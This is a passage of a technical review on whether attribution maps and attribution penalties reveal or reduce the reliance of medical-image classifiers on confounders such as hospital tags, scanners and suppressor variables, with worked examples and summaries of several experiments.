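Sarpong and Commey distinguish two versions of SHAP. The interventional version fills in missing pixels independently of the visible ones, while the conditional version fills them in with values that are likely given the visible ones. The two agree only when the features are independent. On scanner B, a bright background makes bright lungs more likely, so the conditional version attributes some of the prediction to the background, outside the lungs, even though the model never uses it. This could alert an inspector to the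 scanner. But the conditional version would also attribute some of the prediction to the token in a model that relies only on genuine disease, if the token and the disease are correlated in the data.

An attribution penalty can shift a classifier's reliance on a confounder into the permitted region. Suppose the two-feature model has a third feature, $x_3$, which identifies the hospital from inside the lungs as reliably as the token does from the corner. Since $x_3$ always equals $x_2$, the classification loss depends only on the sum of their weights, and training without a penalty might divide the total of 2.20 equally between them. Penalising $w_2^2$ moves the whole weight to $x_3$. For any positive $\lambda$, the forbidden region then has zero attribution, accuracy stays at 90%, and the patient with a lung finding still has a probability of 97% at one hospital and 31% at the other. The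 network also passes a paired marker test for the token.

When two features carry the same information, the data don't determine how a network divides the weight between them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) builds on this and shows formally that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, complete and stable across equally good models. *Signal or noise?* found such instability in practice, in electrocardiogram classifiers. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points all performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. The networks may have used different evidence, or the maps may be unreliable. Either way, low attribution to a confounder in one training run is weak evidence about the next, which matters if a manufacturer retrains its device after approval.

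Gradients can reveal reliance on the scanner if the inspector tests the right change to the image. Raising the gain from 1 to 1.2 changes every pixel's value in proportion to its brightness. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its change and adding up the results gives $40\times0.50\times0.2=4$, exactly the change in the logit. A mask can't test this change because it divides the image into regions, and the gain affects all of them at once. An inspector who knows enough to try this sum could also multiply the image by 1.2 and run the model again.

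### A background strip that improves the diagnosis

An attribution in the forbidden region also does not necessarily mean that the model relies on a confounder. Let $s$ be 1 for a patient with the disease and $-1$ for one without it, and let $d$ be a disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 that brightens or darkens the whole radiograph, such as a variation in exposure. The model receives the brightness of the lungs, $x_1=s+d$, and the brightness of a strip of background beside the body, $x_2=d$. The strip on its own carries no information about the disease, but the best model is $x_1-x_2$, which uses the strip to remove the disturbance and recovers $s$ exactly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same two-feature example.

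The input gradient of this model is $(1,-1)$, so half of the absolute attribution falls on the strip. For a patient with the disease and $d=3$, Integrated Gradients from a black baseline assigns 4 to the lungs and $-3$ to the strip. An inspector who had marked the background as forbidden would reject the model.

Suppose the developer then penalises the strip until its weight is zero. The remaining model uses only $x_1$ and, if the disturbance has a bell-shaped distribution, classifies 84% of patients correctly instead of all of them. Its attribution map is cleaner, but it now depends on the exposure, which the original model did not. Raising $d$ by 1 raises both $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 1, which leaves $x_1-x_2$ unchanged but raises the penalised model's output by 1.

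Claim (b), that the output stays the same when the confounder alone changes, must therefore specify how the confounder changes. Painting over the strip changes the best model's output, because it alters $x_2$ without altering the lungs, but retaking the radiograph at a different exposure leaves the output the same. Hospitals care about the second change, because painting over strips of background isn't part of routine work.

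### Suppressor variables in general

Statisticians call a feature like the strip a suppressor variable. It improves a prediction without being predictive itself. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), raised the problem for brain imaging, where researchers were reading a model's large weights as signs of brain activity related to the task. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a clinical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model gives age a weight to correct for it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, point out that a watermark lying across the object of interest in an image could also act as a suppressor, because a network may need to detect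 the watermark to discount it.

The weight on a suppressor can be very large. In the general model of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), the suppressor's weight divided by the informative feature's weight equals the disturbance's strength in the informative feature divided by its strength in the suppressor. If the disturbance is ten times as strong in the lungs as in the strip, the model has to weight the strip ten times as heavily as the lungs to cancel it. Keeping only the top-ranked features therefore doesn't help, because a suppressor can be among them.

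Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of attribution methods do in a noisier version of the example. The disease is again $\pm1$ and affects only $x_1$, and the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

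$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},\qquad \alpha=\Big(1+\big(c\,s_1/s_2\big)^2\Big)^{-1/2}$$

With $c=0.8$, $s_1^2=0.8$ and $s_2^2=0.5$, the paper's values for one illustration, the weights are 0.70 and $-0.71$. The suppressor's weight is slightly larger in absolute value than that of the feature carrying the disease signal. Dropping the suppressor would lower accuracy from about 97% to 87%.

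Wilming and colleagues derived each method's output from these weights. The input gradient equals the weights, and LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to them. The usual form of SHAP gives the suppressor a score of $w_2x_2$, while the conditional form gives it a score that also depends on $x_1$. Integrated Gradients gives the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the suppressor's value differs from the baseline. Common tests of faithfulness have the same problem, because they measure how much performance drops when a feature is deleted or scrambled, and doing this to the suppressor does lower performance.

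The methods that assigned the suppressor exactly zero all use the statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. The strip has no covariance with $x_1-x_2$, so it scores zero. But a score based on covariance doesn't describe what the model computes, so Pattern could not certify that a model ignores the token. As long as the token and the disease are correlated, the output of any model that detects the disease well covaries with the token, even if the model doesn't use the corner.

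Haufe and colleagues propose that an attribution method should, at minimum, mark a feature as important only if that feature is statistically associated with the diagnosis. They call this the statistical association property, and conclude that methods without it can't answer questions about confounding because they can't separate a confounder from a suppressor. That seems right for an inspector who knows nothing about the data. But a developer who has already counted how often the token appears with each diagnosis knows that the two are associated, and wants to know only whether the model uses the token. The suppressor results don't rule out using an attribution to help answer that narrower question, but they do show that a high attribution alone doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut.

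The mathematics covers linear models with a suppressor that is completely independent of the diagnosis, but Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be fully independent of it. A strip of background may carry a little information about the hospital and also help to correct the exposure. In that case, there is no single correct attribution to use as the penalty's target.

### The impossibility theorems

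Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, ask more generally how much anyone can infer about a model's behaviour from its attributions. They treat the inference as a statistical test. An inspector sees the attributions for an image and decides between two hypotheses, for instance that the output depends on a certain feature for inputs near that image, or that it doesn't. The test's sensitivity is its chance of catching a model that depends on the feature, and its specificity is its chance of clearing one that doesn't. An inspector who ignores the attributions and flips a coin gets 50% on each. A biased coin raises one and lowers the other, but the two still add up to 100%.

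Under the theorem's assumptions, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a sum above 100%. The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. Linearity means, roughly, that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution comes only from its own function. The theorem also requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question, and a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the image and differently farther away. Neural networks are easily flexible enough.

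A small example shows why these assumptions cause trouble. Suppose the corner of the radiograph is one feature that can be black, ordinary background or a token, and that it adds a separate term to the logit. Completeness and linearity then require the corner's attribution to equal its term for the actual image minus its term for the baseline. Consider three models applied to an image that contains the token, with a black baseline.

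| Term added for black | For background | For token | Attribution to the token | Change when background replaces the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The models in the first two rows have the same attribution, but only one of them relies on the token. The model in the last row has a large attribution but does not rely on the token, because it reacts only to a black corner, which no real radiograph has. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the radiograph and the black image, and a flexible model can have any output for the black image without changing its predictions for patients.

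Bilodeau and colleagues prove a corollary for spurious features, which is close to the problem a regulator faces. In their experiments on image networks, attributions did little better than guessing. They propose instead to state the question precisely and run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. A regulator who wants to know only about the token and the ordinary background needs two runs per image.

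The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which behave the same way far from the image as they do near it. The input gradient can still predict the effect of a tiny change to the image, since that is what a derivative measures. The theorem also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM isn't complete, but that isn't evidence in Grad-CAM's favour.

The result also concerns the worst case. For every model with a given behaviour, the class contains another with the same attributions and different behaviour, but ordinary training may seldom produce such a misleading model. The theorem therefore does not show that all attribution maps are worthless. However, the possible rarity of misleading models is less reassuring once the developer trains against the map, because training then favours any model with low attributions, including misleading ones.

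### When a low attribution does limit reliance

Let $x^0$ be a radiograph without the marker, $x^1$ the same radiograph with it, and $\delta=x^1-x^0$ the difference, which is zero outside the marker. For a differentiable model $f$, the effect of the marker on the logit is

$$f(x^1)-f(x^0)=\int_0^1\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x^0+t\delta\big)\,\delta_i\,dt$$

A marker's effect on the classifier's output is the input gradient times the change in the image, integrated as the marker is gradually added. A low attribution limits how much the classifier can rely on the marker when it limits this whole integral.

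In a linear model, such as the two-feature logistic one, a low attribution does imply that a region has little effect on the output, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Even then, the inspector has to check the size of the forbidden region's attribution as well as its share of the total. Positive and negative attributions cancel in the output, so their absolute values might add up to 200 logits across an image for a patient near the decision boundary. A corner with 2% of that total can still move the logit by 4.

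In a nonlinear model, the gradient has to stay small along the whole path from marker absent to marker present. If $G$ is the largest length of the gradient over the marker's pixels at any point on the path, then

$$|f(x^1)-f(x^0)|\le G\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

If a marker changes 20 by 20 pixels from black (0) to white (1), then $\lVert\delta\rVert_2=20$. To guarantee that the marker moves the logit by no more than 0.1, enough to shift a probability from 50% to 52.5%, $G$ can't exceed 0.005. Each pixel's gradient can look negligible even when $G$ is well above that limit, because small gradients add up over many pixels. If each of the 400 pixels has a gradient of 0.01, the marker moves the logit by 4.

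Gradients at the two ends can bound the marker's effect if the inspector also knows how fast the slope can change in between. If the slope with respect to opacity is zero at both ends and changes at a rate of at most $K$, the marker's effect is at most $K/4$. In the saturation example, $K=24$, which gives a limit of 6 against a true effect of 4. This limit is valid but too loose to be useful for certification. Lowering it to 0.1 requires either $K\le0.4$ or more measurements. With $K=24$, the limit would be 0.1 if the slope were also zero at 59 evenly spaced points in between.

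Integrated Gradients needs no bound if the baseline is the same radiograph without the marker. Only the marker's pixels differ from the baseline, so by completeness their attributions sum to exactly $f(x^1)-f(x^0)$ for any differentiable model. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the baseline is now the alternative the inspector is asking about. But the sum is just the result of a paired marker test, which the inspector can get without gradients by subtracting one output from the other.

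All these conditions assume that $\delta$ contains the entire confounder. When the confounder is the scanner, $\delta$ covers the whole image, so a limit on gradients outside the lungs misses the scanner's effect inside them. If the scanner also changes noise and blur, the inspector has to model those changes or scan the same patient twice.

Trained networks meet the conditions only in part. Most imaging networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the network is piecewise linear. Within one piece, a low gradient at one image limits the effect of a change. But changing a marker from absent to fully visible may cross many pieces, and the input-gradient penalty acts only on pieces that contain training images. Training never used the intermediate images, in which the marker is half-transparent, so the penalty may not act on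 the pieces that contain them.

Multiplying the most that each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs gives a limit for the whole network, but the product grows quickly with the number of layers. If each of 50 layers can stretch a difference by 20%, the limit is a factor of about 9,100. For the 400-pixel marker, that allows a change of about 180,000 logits.

A developer can come closer to the path condition by inserting markers of random opacity into the training images and penalising the gradient there. In the saturation example, a marker at 90% opacity has a slope of 2.16, so the penalty would have a nonzero gradient to reduce. The penalty still controls the gradient only for the patients and marker styles in the training set. Checking it on a new patient requires a copy of the radiograph with the marker added or removed, and running the network on both versions then measures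 the network's reliance on the marker directly.

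## Experiments on whether the penalty reduces reliance on confounders

In theory, a network can satisfy an attribution penalty and still rely on the confounder, but only experiments can show how often training produces such a network. Researchers usually train one network with the penalty and one without it, then compare their predictions on test images in which the link between confounder and disease is reversed or the confounder is assigned at random. Some also divide the test images by diagnosis and by presence of the confounder, and report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy for the group on which the network does worst. If a network treats a hospital tag as a sign of health, that group should be the sick patients with a tag.

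These measures test claim (c), that performance holds when the confounder's link to the disease breaks. Most studies also measure how much of the attribution map falls in the permitted region, which tests claim (a), and a few rely mainly on that measurement.

### Reversing the hospital or the view

Viviano and colleagues ran two experiments on chest radiographs. In the first, they trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, using images pooled from the NIH and PadChest, a Spanish collection. In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest and 90% of those without it from the NIH. The validation and test sets reversed these proportions, so a network that responded only to the hospital would have a test AUC of 0.10. In the second experiment, the disease was pneumonia and the confounder was the view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient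 from front to back or back to front. The correlation was again 90% in the 2,696 training images and was reversed in the test set.

The region permitted by the masks was a central circle in the heart experiment and the radiologists' boxes around the pneumonia in the other experiment. The researchers trained each kind of network ten times and measured the overlap between the maps and the masks as intersection over union (IoU).

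| Training | AUC, hospital reversed | IoU | AUC, view reversed | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

In the hospital experiment, GradMask improved both the map and the AUC, but the gain in AUC was small. Ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 when hospital and disease were unrelated, so the confounder lowered the AUC by 0.23. GradMask recovered 0.04 of that loss. Shuffling the pixels outside the mask recovered 0.07 and left the IoU almost unchanged. Both gains are about twice their standard error over ten runs, but the difference between them is only about one standard error, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better.

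An inspector would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the attribution maps. The networks trained on shuffled images put even more attribution on the patients' shoulders, on average, than the ordinary networks, yet they had the highest AUC. Perhaps they never learned to respond to intact shoulders, which would leave large gradients there that have little to do with identifying the hospital.

The view was a much stronger confounder. The ordinary network's AUC was 0.20, close to the 0.10 of a network that responds only to the view. GradMask produced the best maps and raised the AUC to 0.49, a large change in behaviour but no better than guessing. GradMask reached 0.75 when view and disease were unrelated, so it doesn't prevent a network from learning the signs of pneumonia. Plausibly, the network used both the signs and the view, and they cancelled out on the reversed images.

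Activation difference, which penalises the distance between the network's internal responses to the intact and the shuffled image, had the highest AUC, 0.68, although its maps were barely better than the ordinary network's. It did worse than ordinary training when view and disease were unrelated, scoring 0.60 against 0.76.

The poor results for Right for the Right Reasons, the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, need a different explanation, because the penalty didn't improve the maps either. These networks therefore aren't examples of a model relying on a shortcut while its map looks clean. The researchers found that the attribution-based methods were generally more sensitive to training settings than the others. This penalty also falls to zero for patients to whom a two-class model assigns both classes with equal probability.

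Across all the runs, networks with better maps tended to generalise better on a set of synthetic images in which the confounder had its own location. The radiographs showed no such relationship. Viviano and colleagues concluded that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image, and that this casts doubt on using attribution maps to diagnose it.

### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

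Real radiographs contain many confounders, which makes it hard to tell why a penalty fails. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) therefore built images with a confounder they controlled. Each image shows an item of clothing from one of ten classes, pasted onto a small photograph, and the network has to identify the class. The confounder is a coloured square in the upper left corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. In the main test it matched 10% of the time, which is chance with ten classes.

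They compared two objectives that act on the attribution map with two that act on the images. Invariance penalises the share of the input-gradient attribution that falls outside the item, and Alignment rewards a map that resembles the item's outline. Sufficiency gives the network extra copies of the images, with everything except the item replaced by a uniform average colour. Uncertainty trains the network to give all ten classes the same probability when the item is covered.

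The attribution objectives improved the maps far more than the predictions. On average, they raised the share of attribution on the item by up to 14 percentage points but accuracy on the randomised test by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. The researchers chose each objective's strength using accuracy on the randomised test images, so all these accuracy gains are somewhat overstated. They give detailed results for ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, and report the same pattern for a vision transformer, which had less room to improve.

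They also tested reliance more directly by showing the networks either the item alone on a plain background or the confounder alone. An ordinary ResNet18 trained with patches classified the patch alone more accurately than the item alone, even when the patch had matched the class in only half the training images. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the item most consistently. Invariance and Alignment also helped in some settings, but their effects were smaller and less consistent.

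This comparison somewhat favours Sufficiency, because Sufficiency adds the same kind of image, the item alone, to the training set. An objective that includes Uncertainty has a similar advantage on images of the confounder alone, since Uncertainty trains the network not to classify images without an item. But neither objective trains on images with a randomly assigned confounder, and Sufficiency performed better on those too.

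The formulas may partly explain why Invariance and Alignment have a weak effect. Both normalise the map, so, as with the Grad-CAM penalty, training can lower the patch's share of the attribution without making the network less sensitive to the patch. Suppose the total gradient is 3 on the item and 1 on the patch, so the patch has 25% of the attribution. If training raises the gradient on the item to 9, the patch's share drops to 10%, although the network responds to the patch as before.

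Dembinsky and colleagues then tested whether the retrained networks' maps were faithful. Their test replaces pixels with an average value, 5% at a time, starting with those with the highest attribution, and checks at each step whether the network still predicts the same class. It then repeats the process starting with the lowest attribution. A map scores well if the prediction changes quickly in the first sequence and slowly in the second. An ordinary network's map can score very well on this test, because it correctly highlights the patch the network relies on.

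Attribution maps could become less faithful even when the network relied less on the confounder. With backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved both accuracy and reliance on the item, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods tested. Faithfulness also fell when all four objectives were combined on patches with a 95% match, even though accuracy on the randomised test rose, the network relied more on the item and less on the patch, and the maps moved to the item. The researchers attribute this to training having moved the maps towards the item further than it moved the network's behaviour. An inspector looking at these maps would be right that the network had improved but would overestimate by how much.

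### Penalties that improved predictions

Other experiments, several of which used the gradient itself instead of its normalised share, have found larger gains in prediction. The plain input-gradient penalty acts only at the training images. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) extends it to a neighbourhood of each image. The procedure looks for the change to the forbidden pixels, up to a chosen size, that makes the gradient on those pixels largest, and penalises the gradient at the changed image.

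Finding the worst case takes too much computation, so the penalty approximates it. One version samples changes at random, and another uses an adversarial search, which moves step by step towards a worse case. Both can miss the worst one. A certified version calculates an upper limit on the worst case, using interval arithmetic through every layer of the network.

They tested these methods on two sets of skin images. In the first, they added a coloured patch to the corner of each image, and the patch's colour predicted the diagnosis in training but not in the test. The second contains real coloured patches, which appear beside many benign lesions. The table also includes IBP-Ex, an earlier method that penalises a calculated limit on how much the output itself can change when the forbidden pixels change.

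| Training | Worst group, added patch | Average, added patch | Worst group, real patches | Average, real patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.4% | 50.3% | 51.7% | 82.0% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 68.3% | 68.4% | 63.0% | 72.5% |
| IBP-Ex | 67.5% | 68.9% | 69.6% | 82.8% |
| Neighbourhood, random sample | 69.5% | 71.1% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
| Neighbourhood, adversarial search | 70.5% | 72.3% | 66.7% | 85.7% |
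| Neighbourhood, certified | 78.1% | 78.2% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

With the added patch, the ordinary network classified only half the images correctly on a two-class task, so it had learned little except the patch. The plain input-gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points. This is good evidence that an attribution penalty can make a network rely less on a localised confounder, because the test broke the patch's link to the diagnosis and the researchers scored the predictions.

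The plain penalty achieved this without producing a useful guarantee. Ghitu and colleagues calculated how widely the gradient at a forbidden pixel could vary if the forbidden pixels changed. The range was about 6,700 for the ordinary network, 5,800 with the plain penalty, and 1.3 with the certified version. Such calculated ranges are loose, so the true variation may be much smaller. But the plain penalty's figure is almost no help to a developer who needs to prove that a region has little influence.

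With the real patches, the plain penalty raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by almost 10 points. It made the gradient very stable in the forbidden region, with a range of 0.0017 compared with 0.42 for the ordinary network, but the gradient was nearly as stable in the permitted region. The researchers conclude that the penalised network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as the patches. The version with random samples did best, raising worst-group accuracy by 26 points and average accuracy by 5.

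The results with real patches are weaker evidence about reliance than those with added patches. The test has only three groups: benign lesions without a patch, benign lesions with a patch, and cancers. It includes no cancers with a patch, where a network that treats patches as a sign of health would be most dangerous. The ordinary network's accuracy was 51.7% on its worst group and averaged about 97% on the other two. A network could score quite differently on the worst group by calling more or fewer borderline lesions benign, without changing its response to patches.

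Rieger and colleagues had faced the same limitation when they tested CDEP on photographs from this collection. CDEP did better than both ordinary training and the input-gradient penalty, on the full test set and on the test images without patches. The patch-free images are the fairer comparison because the shortcut can't help there. But this test also has no cancers with patches beside them, so although it shows better diagnosis without the confounder, it doesn't show what the network does when a patch is present.

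Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) included the missing group in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*. They trained networks to tell healthy knees from arthritic ones on 1,000 radiographs, after adding the letter L or R at the edge of some images as a hospital tag. Half of the healthy knees had a tag, but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones did. The 400 test images contained equal numbers of healthy and arthritic knees with and without tags. As expected, the ordinary network tended to classify arthritic knees with a tag as healthy.

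A program, rather than a radiologist, produced the masks for this experiment. It selected the 256 training images on which the network was most confident, since a network tends to be confident when it can use a shortcut. For each image, it computed an attribution map and grouped the positive attribution into seven clusters. GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision and language model, then judged whether each cluster covered relevant anatomy, using a short description of each diagnosis written by a person. The rejected clusters became the forbidden region for a further round of training with Ross and colleagues' penalty.

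Worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 16 percentage points over seven runs, with no loss of overall accuracy, though each group had only about 100 test images. The masks seem to account for at least part of the gain, because better masks gave a larger one. With GPT-4o-mini, only 42% of the rejected clusters contained part of a tag, and the gain was 9 points. These figures rose to 87% and 16 points with GPT-4o, and to 100% and 20 points with GPT-5.

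A method that uses no attribution map did even better on the worst group of knees. It discards training images until all groups are the same size, so the tag no longer predicts the diagnosis. But it lost much overall accuracy, and someone has to record which images have a tag. Koebler and colleagues also report a significant improvement on skin photographs with coloured bandages. The training set had about ten cancers with a bandage, and in the test set bandages were equally common in both classes.

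In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias via layer-wise relevance propagation optimization*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) present evidence from chest radiographs that the penalty reduces reliance on confounders. Their method, ISNet, penalises attribution to the background using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer to the pixels. When they inserted artificial confounders into image backgrounds, ISNet's predictions were more robust than those of the comparison networks. ISNet was also better at detecting COVID-19 and tuberculosis on radiographs from outside sources. The test with artificial confounders gives more direct evidence about reliance, because radiographs from a new hospital differ from the training images in many ways at once.

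### Gains measured on the map

*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an improvement in the attribution map as though it were an improvement in the predictions. It defines framing sensitivity as the tendency of a prediction to change when the surroundings of the evidence change but the evidence does not. That is the opposite of claim (b), and one could test it by altering the image outside the lungs. But the score the paper computes for it is the share of the attribution map that falls outside the lung mask, which concerns claim (a).

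The gap between the two is especially important because of their training method. It uses class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that weights the last layer's feature maps by the classifier's weights for a class. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these maps from real lung masks, and training rewards the classifier when the discriminator classifies its map as a real mask. The classifier therefore learns to produce lung-shaped maps regardless of the diagnosis.

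An attribution map of the last layer can highlight only the lungs even when the evidence came from elsewhere in the image. Each cell of that layer combines information from an area much larger than the cell, which in a deep network can be the entire radiograph. Information about a token in the corner can therefore reach a cell that lies over the lungs, and the map will then show that information as coming from the lungs.

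The researchers also report two measures based on predictions. One is the F1 score, which combines the share of sick patients the classifier finds with the share of its positive results that are correct. The other is how often the predicted class changes when the image is rotated slightly. Both are useful, but neither involves changing a confounder or its link to the diagnosis.

In a later paper, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the same group dropped the discriminator. The new method penalises the classifier if more of the attribution map falls outside the lungs than inside. It also blurs, scrambles or darkens the lungs and penalises the classifier if one of these changes affects its output much more than the others. For DenseNet-121, a widely used network, F1 rose from 0.899 to 0.931 and the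 share of attribution inside the lungs from 90.4% to 93.6%.

The cleaner map probably doesn't explain the better F1. The map penalty is zero whenever at least half of the attribution lies inside the lungs, and the ordinary network already had about 90% of its attribution there on average. At that level, the penalty would have no effect on training for a typical image. The gain could come from the altered images, but the researchers compare ordinary training only with both penalties together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

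The test images also limit what the F1 scores show. The researchers split a public collection of radiographs from several hospitals and countries into halves for training and testing, so any link between an image's source and its diagnosis would appear in both halves. Before the split, they added altered copies of radiographs to give each of the four classes 5,000 images. Only 1,345 of the viral pneumonia images were originals, so unless all copies of an image were kept in the same half, many test images had a near copy in the training half. The researchers acknowledge that lung masks don't mark the disease itself, so a better-aligned map does not ensure that the classifier uses relevant evidence.

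Koebler and colleagues report separate results for the model's reliance on the confounder and the plausibility of its attribution maps. Besides testing the model on knees with and without tags, they showed maps from before and after the extra training to 18 people with a background in data science. The participants judged the later maps closer to their expectations in 86% of cases. This result alone would show only that the maps had become more plausible. The study's evidence about reliance is the worst-group accuracy.

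### Why the gains vary

How much a penalty can improve accuracy depends first on how much the confounder has reduced it. The earlier two-feature model, trained without a penalty, is right only 50% of the time when the tokens are random, and removing the token's weight raises this to 80%. But if the token matches the diagnosis in only 70% of training patients instead of 90%, the model already follows the lung finding whenever the two features disagree. The penalty then cannot improve accuracy, although the token still shifts each patient's predicted probability.

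The experiments broadly fit this. Dembinsky and colleagues found almost no gain with weak correlations, no notable gain without a confounder, and the clearest gains at 95%. In Ghitu and colleagues' test with added patches, the networks started at chance and had much more accuracy to recover. A small average gain can therefore hide a larger one in the settings that matter. A penalty may also reduce reliance on a confounder without visibly affecting accuracy, and a paired marker test could detect that reduction.

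The damage a confounder does depends on how easy it is to learn as well as on its correlation with the class. A coloured square dominated the predictions even when it matched the class only half the time. In Viviano and colleagues' experiments, the correlation was 90% for both pneumonia and an enlarged heart, but the confounder did far more damage for pneumonia. Without a confounder, ordinary training had reached an AUC of 0.76 for pneumonia and 0.93 for an enlarged heart. A network probably relies more on the confounder when the disease is hard to see.

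How much of the loss a mask can recover depends on where the confounder is. A patch or tag lies entirely in the forbidden region, so a network that stops using that region also stops using the confounder. A colour cast also covers the item, so when Sufficiency replaces the background with a uniform colour, the item keeps its tint and the extra training images still contain the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues found that Sufficiency lost most of its advantage with the colour cast and the attribution objectives became more competitive, though their gains remained small. The view of a chest radiograph and the hospital's scanner pose the same difficulty because they also affect the permitted region.

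The confounder's location and correlation don't fully explain how much a penalty helps. The plain gradient penalty gained 20 points against a corner patch on skin images, while Invariance and Alignment gained very little on average across confounders that included a corner patch. The plain penalty acts on the gradient's size and the other two act on its distribution, which could explain part of the difference. But the two studies also used different networks, images, correlations and penalty strengths, so the comparison doesn't show why the gains differed.

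The penalty's effect also depends on the quality of the masks. Ghitu and colleagues deliberately damaged their masks and measured the effect on worst-group accuracy. Enlarging a mask did the most harm, because the penalty then also suppressed features the network needed. Shifting it also did harm, particularly on the skin images, where the masks were large. Shrinking it made little difference. Their certified version kept its accuracy on digit images even when most of the masks were missing, so they advise developers to make masks accurate before collecting more of them. This suggests that a generous mask around a chest drain in a radiograph could reduce accuracy more than a tight one, since the penalty would also suppress features from part of the lung.

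Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that even with accurate masks, a network may come to rely more heavily on confounders that no mask covers, so their method depends on someone finding the confounders first. Worst-group accuracy has the same limitation, because researchers can divide the test images only by confounders they know about. A network that had switched from relying on a hospital tag to relying on the scanner could still score well on patients with and without the tag.

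## Experiments on whether attribution maps reveal a known confounder

To test whether an inspector can spot a shortcut from attribution maps, researchers need networks whose reliance on it they already know. They usually train one network on images in which a marker predicts the class and another on images in which it doesn't, then compare the maps. The check's sensitivity is the share of networks relying on the confounder that it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of networks not relying on it that it flags. None of the networks in these experiments was trained to hide its reliance from the maps, which makes the inspector's task easier.

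### Building networks with a known dependence

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used hand radiographs classified into five stages of growth, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. As an artificial confounder, they added a hospital tag with the letters MGH, vertical stripes, or a background blur to the training images of a single class. On the hand radiographs, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

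They confirmed each network's dependence with a spurious score. They took images without the confounder that the network did not assign to the confounded class $j$, added the confounder, and counted how many switched to that class:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(\hat y(x^{+})=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the confounder, and $\hat y$ is the predicted class. A network counted as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three confounders.

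The score is a paired marker test that records only whether the predicted class changes, so a normal network can still respond to the tag. For example, if the tag raises the probability of the confounded class from 5% to 40% but another class stays ahead, the score doesn't change. The two cut-offs also exclude every network with a score between 0.1 and 0.85, a range that might include networks trained with a partly successful attribution penalty.

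Clark and colleagues instead used performance to establish whether networks relied on a confounder. They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 4,800 photographs of each, with a translucent white watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. They trained other networks on the same photographs with the watermark on half of each class, or with no watermarks. For each version, they trained 25 networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table gives the average AUC on three kinds of test set.

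| Watermark in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: half of each class | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

When the watermark stopped predicting the class, the AUC of the confounded networks fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so they had learned a shortcut. The balanced networks were trained on just as many watermarks, but these didn't help distinguish cats from dogs, and the networks' AUC did not change across test sets. They serve as a control because any difference between the two groups' attribution maps must come from what the watermark predicted in training rather than from its presence.

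### Maps of images that contain the marker

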